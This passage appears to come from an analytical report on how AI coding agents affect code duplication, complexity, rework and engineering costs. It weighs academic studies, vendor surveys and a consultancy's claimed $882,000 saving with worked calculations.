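Academic researchers have compared projects that adopted AI tools with similar ones that didn't. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups. If the share of duplicated lines rises by 20% in projects that adopt an agent and by 10% in the others, the estimated effect is an increase of about 9% (1.20 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.09).

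*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 that had similar histories. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) did the same for a wider range of coding agents, separating 401 projects in which an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that had already used an AI editor. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided nearly the same projects by whether they kept context files or other AI settings in the repository.

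| Projects | Complexity | Warnings | Share of lines duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor | +42% | +30% | +7%* |
| Agent as first AI tool | +35% | +18% | +8%* |
| Agent after an AI editor | +43% | +19%* | −1%* |
| Agent first, no AI settings | +53% | +24% | +15% |
| Agent first, with AI settings | +27% | +14% | +14% |

\* Not statistically significant.

All three studies used SonarQube, a program that checks code without running it. Complexity rose substantially in all three and stayed high, partly because the projects grew. Using another model that accounted for each project's monthly size and activity, He and colleagues estimated that Cursor directly raised complexity by 9%. Agarwal and colleagues found a few signs that adopters already differed from the matched projects before the agents arrived, so the true effect could be smaller than in the table.

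The results for duplication are much less clear. Agarwal and colleagues describe the effects as small and inconsistent, and suggest that the main risk is complexity, not copying. But when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues split the agent-first projects into two groups, duplication rose by about 15% in both. The average should therefore also be near 15%, but the earlier paper reported 8%, so the estimate seems to depend heavily on details of the analysis. The 8% was also imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 1% to a rise of about 18%.

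A small effect on duplicated lines doesn't rule out a large effect on missed reuse. SonarQube detects repeated blocks of code, so an agent that rewrites `vat_on_fee` in its own words adds complexity but little or no measured duplication. RepoReuse found agents doing this. Duplication is also measured as a share, and the number of lines added each month rose by 77% in the agent-first projects, so even an unchanged share would mean more duplicated lines to maintain.

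Complexity rose half as much in projects with AI settings as in those without, but there was almost no difference in duplication. This fits the weak results for ordinary context files. However, teams that write such files may also review code more carefully, and some may have added the files only after problems appeared. Duplication rose most, by 31%, in 40 projects with instructions for coordinating several agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that these were the heaviest users, but the group is small.

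Marchezan and colleagues provide the best evidence against a general decline. They compared 50 long-lived Java and Python projects as they stood in 2021, 2024 and 2026. By 2026, all of them contained traces of coding agents. Code quality was mostly stable. Code smells, patterns that often indicate poor design, became less common. In Python, the median fell from 0.30 per function to 0.20. In the Java projects, the median share of duplicated lines fell from 6.4% in 2021 to 6.25% in 2024, then rose again.

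These projects had no comparison group, so other improvements could have hidden harm from agents. Dividing by the number of functions also makes a project look better when it gains many small, simple ones. Still, these are established projects with experienced maintainers, while half of the projects that adopted Cursor had three contributors or fewer. Careful review may well prevent much of the damage, which would be good news for DesignVerse's clients, who have about 20 engineers working on each system.

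These findings depend on code-analysis tools that often disagree. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) used Cursor to generate ten programs averaging about 17,000 lines. The programs did 91% of what they were supposed to do, and duplication was among their most common design problems. SonarQube found 3,193 problems and CodeScene, a rival tool, found 1,305, but only 133 appeared on both lists. The researchers also discarded 1,612 false alarms from SonarQube. The before-and-after studies covered too many projects for anyone to check the warnings by hand.

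### When a copy is sensible

Copying code can sometimes be good engineering, according to a 2008 study by Kapser and Godfrey that Marchezan and colleagues cite. Suppose the bank opens a branch in Dublin and its engineers copy `vat_on_fee` for Irish VAT. The two versions look almost the same, but the UK and Ireland set VAT separately. A single routine with options for both countries would be harder to read, and a mistake in a change for Ireland could overcharge customers in London.

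A useful test is whether the copies ought to change together. The booking screen and the invoice must always use the same rate, so they should call the same routine. The Irish version should be able to change separately. Counting repeated lines doesn't distinguish between these cases, so an 81% rise in duplication doesn't show how much harm has increased.

There is less evidence that copied code causes faults than its reputation suggests. GitClear's press page quotes an InfoWorld article that links copied blocks to 15% to 50% more defects. That figure is second-hand, and GitClear sells the measurement. The link also doesn't establish a cause, since programmers in a hurry may both copy more and make more mistakes. Kraishan followed merged changes for 90 days and found that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, the five agents differed more from each other than from people. But 90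 days is probably too short to reveal the harm from a home-made VAT calculation, which does no damage until the rate changes.

Copies that result from missed reuse are probably harder to trace than most, because nobody decided to make them. The engineers who copied the routine for Dublin know that two versions exist and can leave a note in both. The agent wrote the invoice's version without finding the original, and the engineer who accepted it may not have known the original existed, so when the rate changes, no record links the two.

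### Whether agents can clean up the copies

Agents can duplicate code cheaply, so they should also be able to merge the duplicates cheaply. Firms put off this cleanup because it takes engineers' time and produces nothing customers can see, and agents reduce the time engineers need to spend on it. On SlopCodeBench, where programs are small, a checkpoint cost an average of $0.20 to $3.17, depending on the model. With the list of bad habits, GPT 5.4's code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The decline in code smells that Marchezan and colleagues found is also consistent with some maintainers already using agents to tidy up.

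GitClear's figures suggest that most firms don't use agents to clean up old code. If agents were doing a lot of this work, legacy refactoring should have become more common, but it fell by 74%. Agents may be able to do it, but few people seem to be asking them to.

Finding the copies is easier than merging them. Standard tools list repeated blocks in a few minutes, although they miss copies that are written differently. Merging is riskier in an old system with few tests. If an agent replaces all three VAT calculations with `vat_on_fee`, it removes the exception for customers who paid before the change, and the bank sends them the wrong invoice. If it keeps the invoice's version, it may apply the exception where the law doesn't allow it. A careful agent would list the differences and ask, and someone at the bank who understands VAT would have to answer.

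## From missed code to engineering hours and money

DesignVerse's cost figures come from one client, which it analysed separately from the benchmark. According to Tătaru, one product took an estimated 9,600 engineering hours to develop without a layer of company context, and about 4,000 with one. DesignVerse valued the 5,600-hour difference at about $882,000. Answering Manolache's "serious questions" about the return on AI tools would also require knowing where the hours went and what the context layer cost.

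### The 9,600-hour estimate

Cutting 5,600 of 9,600 hours is a 58% reduction, and valuing those 5,600 hours at $882,000 implies a rate of $157.50 an hour. At that rate, an engineer who works 1,700 hours a year would cost about $268,000. With overheads, that is plausible for a senior engineer in the United States but high for most of Europe. At $75 an hour, the 5,600 hours would be worth $420,000.

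Tătaru describes the effort on one product, while Constantin writes that the client freed 5,600 hours a year. Both could be right if the product was about a year's work for five or six engineers. Otherwise, the difference is large. Over three years, a yearly saving would be worth $2.6 million, while a single saving would be worth $882,000. A single saving on one product is the safer reading because Tătaru's account is more specific and gives the smaller total.

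"Freed" is also a strong word for a saving calculated from an estimate. Presumably nobody built the product twice, so the 9,600 hours is someone's judgement of how long the work would have taken. Tătaru writes that context reduced the "estimated effort", so the 4,000 may be an estimate too. If the work would really have taken 7,200 hours, a quarter less than the estimate, the saving drops by 43%, to 3,200 hours. If both numbers could be off by a quarter in either direction, the saving could be anywhere from 2,200 to 9,000 hours.

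Software projects usually overrun their estimates, which would make the true saving larger. But a company that sells context has a reason to overestimate the hours needed without its product. And if the engineers in the 9,600-hour version didn't use coding agents, part of the saving came from the agents and not from the context.

### From missed components to $882,000

The cost argument has five steps, and the client's case supports them very unevenly:

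| Step | Support from the client's case |
|---|---|
| Missed components cause rework | None, because the case counts hours and not their causes |
| The rework is large | Some, if the 5,600 hours were mostly rework |
| Company context removes it | Some, since the estimate fell when the client added context |
| A freed hour is worth its full cost | Assumed in the $157.50 |
| The gain exceeds the cost of the context | None, because the $882,000 is the value of the hours before any costs |

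The benchmark scores allow a rough check on the first two steps. Unmanaged agents missed internal components in about 43% of tasks and DesignVerse's system missed them in 8%, so context would prevent a miss in 35% of tasks. If those prevented misses account for all 5,600 hours, and every miss takes equally long to repair, repairs without context would take 5,600 × 43 ÷ 35 = 6,880 hours, or 72% of the project.

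Engineers seem unlikely to spend nearly three-quarters of a project replacing the wrong components. The client's agents may have missed more than those in the benchmark, or the 9,600-hour figure may be too high. More likely, much of the saving came from something else, such as engineers understanding the old system faster because they had its documents. The client would benefit just as much, but the saving would then be weak evidence of the cost of coding drift.

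A missed component also adds repair time only if somebody notices it. If a reviewer at the London bank spots a public calendar in the payment screen, the repair may take half an hour. If nobody does, the bank spends nothing on repairs until the holidays change. The rise in duplicated code that LeadDev reported suggests that many copies pass review, so a firm could have a high miss rate but few hours of rework.

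### How much time goes on repairs

The survey closest to DesignVerse's setting covers 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that build mission-critical software on complex codebases. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that engineers at these companies spend an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. In the previous six months, 81% of the companies had an outage or other incident linked to AI coding tools, and 79% of the leaders said releases were no faster than before AI. About 35% of AI-generated code reached production before the engineering team fully understood it.

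InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) explains that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells software for finding the causes of bugs. The leaders answered for their engineers, and probably few had timed anyone. Engineers on trading platforms have always spent a lot of time debugging, so a reader would also need the figure from before AI to know how much debugging AI added.

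Even at face value, the survey doesn't support a rework share of 72%. Debugging takes up 63% of the time these engineers spend producing and debugging code, and much of that debugging must concern faults unrelated to missed components.

Faros has records of what engineers did, which are better evidence than managers' impressions. The records come from the systems that 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams use to track tasks, store code and log incidents. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters with the least AI use with the two with the most, over about two years up to March 2026.

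| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +33.7% |
| Large features completed per developer | +66.2% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |

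Faros concludes that AI writes more code but not code that is ready for production. The increase in bugs looks less alarming next to the increase in output. Developers finished 33.7% more tasks with 54% more bugs, or about 15% more bugs per task. The size of pull requests grew faster than the number of bugs in them, so bugs per changed line seem to have fallen by about 15%. Both 15% figures are rough estimates because they are calculated from averages over different teams, and Faros says it has yet to test whether larger pull requests explain the increase in bugs.

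The incident figures are harder to reconcile. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet each developer merged more of them. The two measures may come from different groups of teams. Until Faros explains the discrepancy, the 57.9% is the better figure because it doesn't depend on how teams divide their work into pull requests.

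Faros also found that the ratio of deleted lines to added lines rose by 861%. This could be the rework that DesignVerse describes, with engineers accepting code and soon replacing it. Faros offers two other explanations, that teams may finally be clearing out old systems or may be returning sooner to code they were never happy with. At the bank, the ratio would rise whether engineers deleted a week-old calendar that duplicates `next_settlement_day`, which would be rework, or the deprecated `add_working_days` from 2009, which would be overdue maintenance.

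There was no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed low, so the changes include the effects of anything else that happened in those two years. Faros sells software for managing AI in engineering, and recommends that firms build a "context engine", which resembles DesignVerse's product. But Faros didn't compare teams with and without such an engine. The controlled tests of context files, indexes and memories are still much better evidence for the third step of the argument, and their results varied widely.

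### Hours that developers think they save

METR's 2025 randomised trial is still the best warning against relying on estimates of time saved. Dubach summarises the result in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. A task that took an hour without AI would have taken 71 minutes with it, but the developer would have thought it took 50.

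METR doesn't sell a coding tool. The developers in its first trial knew their projects well, and the projects averaged over a million lines, like the systems in DesignVerse's test. But the trial used AI tools from early 2025, and the slowdown it found is now out of date. METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, estimated that developers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% faster to 9% slower. That estimate probably understates the benefit, because some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

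Developers may still misjudge how AI tools affect their speed, even if the tools no longer slow them down. Experienced developers can be wrong about a tool's effect by 39 percentage points on work they have just finished, so an estimate of 9,600 hours for work that nobody did should have at least as wide a margin of error.

Most evidence on time saved comes from asking developers. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) covers more than 500 organisations that use DX's measurement platform. Developers reported that AI saved them an average of 3.9 hours a week in the first quarter of 2026, and daily users reported 4.72. The median organisation's quarterly spending on AI rose from about $1,500 in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly $44,000 in the second quarter of 2026.

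At DesignVerse's rate, saving 3.9 hours a week for 13 weeks is worth about $8,000 per developer. The savings from six developers would cover the median organisation's AI bill, or from twelve developers at $75 an hour. If the reported hours are real and each is worth its full cost, AI tools save firms of any size many times what the tools cost, with or without company context. DX acknowledges that self-reported savings may be biased, and its customers are firms that already invest in measuring developers' work.

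### What a freed hour is worth

The bank pays its engineers the same salaries whether or not an agent saves them time. To turn the 5,600 hours into $882,000 of cash, it would have to employ fewer people, use fewer contractors or avoid new hires. Tătaru's article more carefully describes the hours as freed engineering capacity. Faros advises against cutting staff based on AI's output, because the engineers a firm might dismiss are often the ones catching the AI's mistakes.

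Capacity is valuable if the engineers use it for something the bank needs. In *AI in engineering*, a DX podcast about the same research, the company's deputy chief technology officer, Justin Reock, says the share of time engineers spend on new features has risen by only about one percentage point. In a 40-hour week that is 24 minutes, about a tenth of the time developers say they save. Reock says meetings, interruptions, and waiting for builds and reviews absorb the rest. His colleague Brian Houck describes an organisation that gained about twice as much output from cutting unnecessary meetings as it had from AI.

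The one-point rise is weaker evidence than it sounds. If an agent helps an engineer finish a new feature early and the engineer starts another, the bank gets more features, but the share of time spent on them stays the same. The measured share also depends on how teams label their tasks.

Other research suggests that time is lost between writing code and finishing work. According to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Більше AI-коду*, a study by Harvard researchers found that firms added about 30% more code after they adopted coding agents, but the number of completed tasks did not change significantly. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, which may describe the same study, attributes this to human review, which took 49% longer. If review is the bottleneck, as this suggests, an hour saved in writing code is worth little. An hour of review saved because the code already uses `next_settlement_day`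 could be worth more than the reviewer's wage for that hour.

An hour can also be worth more than $157.50 if it brings a product to market sooner. If the bank expects its new payment screen to earn $50,000 a month, launching it two months early is worth $100,000, apart from the value of the engineers' time. DesignVerse's valuation leaves this out, so it could be too low.

### Paying for the context

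Someone has to collect a firm's documents, connect them to the agents and keep them up to date. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the bank pays $200,000 for a context system and its own engineers spend 600 hours setting it up and maintaining it. At $157.50 an hour, the total cost is $294,500. The result then depends on the size of the saving and on how much of the freed time the bank puts to use:

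| Hours saved | Share put to use | Value of the hours | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | 100% | $882,000 | $587,500 |
| 5,600 | 50% | $441,000 | $146,500 |
| 2,200 | 100% | $346,500 | $52,000 |
| 2,200 | 50% | $173,250 | −$121,250 |

If both estimates could be off by a quarter, 2,200 hours is the low end of the range. The purchase still pays in three of the four cases, so DesignVerse's argument can hold even if its numbers are quite uncertain. But the bank should compare the product with the cheapest alternative, not only with doing nothing. If a one-page list of approved components saved half of the 5,600 hours, only the other half would count towards the $200,000.

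Running costs can be much larger than either. Compare the Cloud's *AI coding generates a £10M question for enterprises* reports that Software Improvement Group's study of 30,000 business systems found agents can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat about code. In one case from the study, agents built a whole system in a week for a token bill of €10 million to €15 million, and the code was nearly unmaintainable. That case is extreme, but it shows why a firm should include tokens in the cost of both versions. Good context might lower the bill by reducing how much agents have to search, or raise it by lengthening every prompt.

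The same study found that the productivity gains from AI disappear in codebases of more than 100,000 lines. The systems in DesignVerse's test are at least ten times that size. If the finding holds, an unmanaged agent is less likely to save time on these systems than on smaller ones, and their owners have the most to gain from a remedy.

Stevens, in *Software Improvement Group releases State of Software 2026 Report*, says that reducing technical debt in a system's code can save €870,000 of developers' time a year. The similarity to DesignVerse's $882,000 is a coincidence and doesn't confirm that figure, because Stevens's figure concerns cleaning up existing code, mostly written by people.

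### Rework as the price of speed

An unmanaged agent can waste time on repairs and still be a good purchase. Suppose a typical task at the bank takes an engineer ten hours by hand. With an agent it takes three, including review, and a missed component adds four hours of repairs:

- With an unmanaged agent, the average is 3 + 0.43 × 4 = 4.7 hours.
- With company context, the average is 3 + 0.08 × 4 = 3.3 hours.

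Context saves a worthwhile 1.4 hours per task, or 30%, but the agent alone already saves 5.3 hours. The bank would do better without the agent only if the average repair took more than 16 hours. An engineering manager with a product to launch could reasonably accept the repairs and deal with context later.

Measurements support the view that output has risen. DX reports an increase of about 25% in merged pull requests, compared with a median increase of 8% in its previous report, and Houck cites research at Microsoft that found AI was a cause of such gains. Faros reports a 66% rise in large features completed, which is probably the most relevant figure for a business because customers notice features. Engineers can also raise the number of pull requests just by dividing their work differently, but it is harder to raise the number of large features that way.

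Navigara's *Big Tech Engineering Performance Rose 150% Per Developer Over 18 Months* claims far more. The company scored 137,592 changes in the public code of Google, Microsoft, Meta, Cloudflare, Vercel and OpenAI. Navigara sells performance measurement for engineering teams, and its result depends on its own scoring method. Public projects are also a small and unusual part of what those firms build. An independent group would need to apply the scoring to private code and check that a home-made calendar doesn't score higher than a call to an existing one.

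Buyers seem to care more about speed than about rework. In a survey by Qodo, which sells AI code review, 63% of engineering leaders said faster delivery would justify spending on better review, and 38% said less rework would. But Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes studies in which developers released more software with AI while working longer hours and fixing more problems after release. If the longer hours are unpaid overtime, they won't appear in the firm's accounts.

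The example also treats every repair as four hours of an engineer's time. In a payments system, an error that reaches customers can lead to compensation, complaints and questions from the regulator. A bank has better reasons than a start-up to pay for prevention, even when the saving in engineering hours is modest.

### What leaders can prove

DesignVerse's case provides more evidence than many firms have about their own tools. Tătaru cites *State of AI Code Quality 2026*, a report in which 90% of engineering leaders said they could report AI's impact to their board, but only 45% had evidence linking the tools' activity to the resulting code. At least 45% of the leaders therefore said they could report AI's impact but lacked that evidence.

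The article doesn't name the report's publisher. Qodo is the most likely source because it published a *State of AI Code Quality* report in 2025, but the title alone isn't proof. If the figures are Qodo's, they come from another company that benefits when engineering leaders worry about AI-generated code.

Cortex's *2026 Benchmark Report* found a similar pattern. In its survey, 33% of respondents were very confident that AI was improving outcomes and had data to prove it, while 58% were somewhat confident, based mostly on anecdotal evidence. A quarter reported a clear positive return on their investment, and half thought the return was probably positive but hadn't quantified it. Cortex also sells software to engineering leaders. Both surveys show that many firms haven't measured their returns, not that the returns are missing.

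### How a firm could measure its own return

The bank could replace the estimates with measurements by timing upcoming tasks in an extended version of the component-use trial suggested earlier. It would randomly assign each task to the agent alone, the agent with a one-page list, or the agent with a full context system. Since every group would use AI, engineers would have less reason to hold tasks back than in METR's follow-up, where some did. The bank would record the hours spent on each task from the first prompt to the final approval, then add the hours spent on repairs over the next six months.

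The calculation is then

net return = (hours saved × share put to use × value of an hour) − (licences + tokens + set-up + upkeep)

Task times vary a lot, so the trial has to be fairly large. If their standard deviation equals their average, the bank needs about 50 tasks per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 58% saving, and about 180 for the same chance of detecting a 30% saving. A team of 20 engineers who each finish two tasks a week could complete three groups of 180 tasks in about three months.

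Reviewers should also record why they sent code back, choosing from a short list of reasons such as a missed component, a wrong result or an unclear request. This would show how much of the rework comes from drift. Firms can also use some records that already exist. Faros suggests checking the age of deleted lines each month to separate the repair of new code from the removal of old code. Undo's report, as Stokel-Walker notes, recommends tracking defects and how long they take to resolve, rather than lines of code. The Drift Index would add little here because it doesn't count hours.

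Atlassian, which owns DX, offers a ready-made report that converts a firm's spending on AI tools into an estimated net dollar figure. Before presenting such a figure to the board, the bank should ask whether the hours used to calculate it came from records or a questionnaire.

A firm that can't run a trial can still test its estimates. The bank could compare its original estimates for ten products finished before it had coding agents with the hours recorded on timesheets. If those products typically took 20% less time than estimated, an estimate of 9,600 hours would fall to 7,680, and a saving of 5,600 hours would fall to 3,680. If they typically took 20% more, the saving would rise to 7,520 hours.
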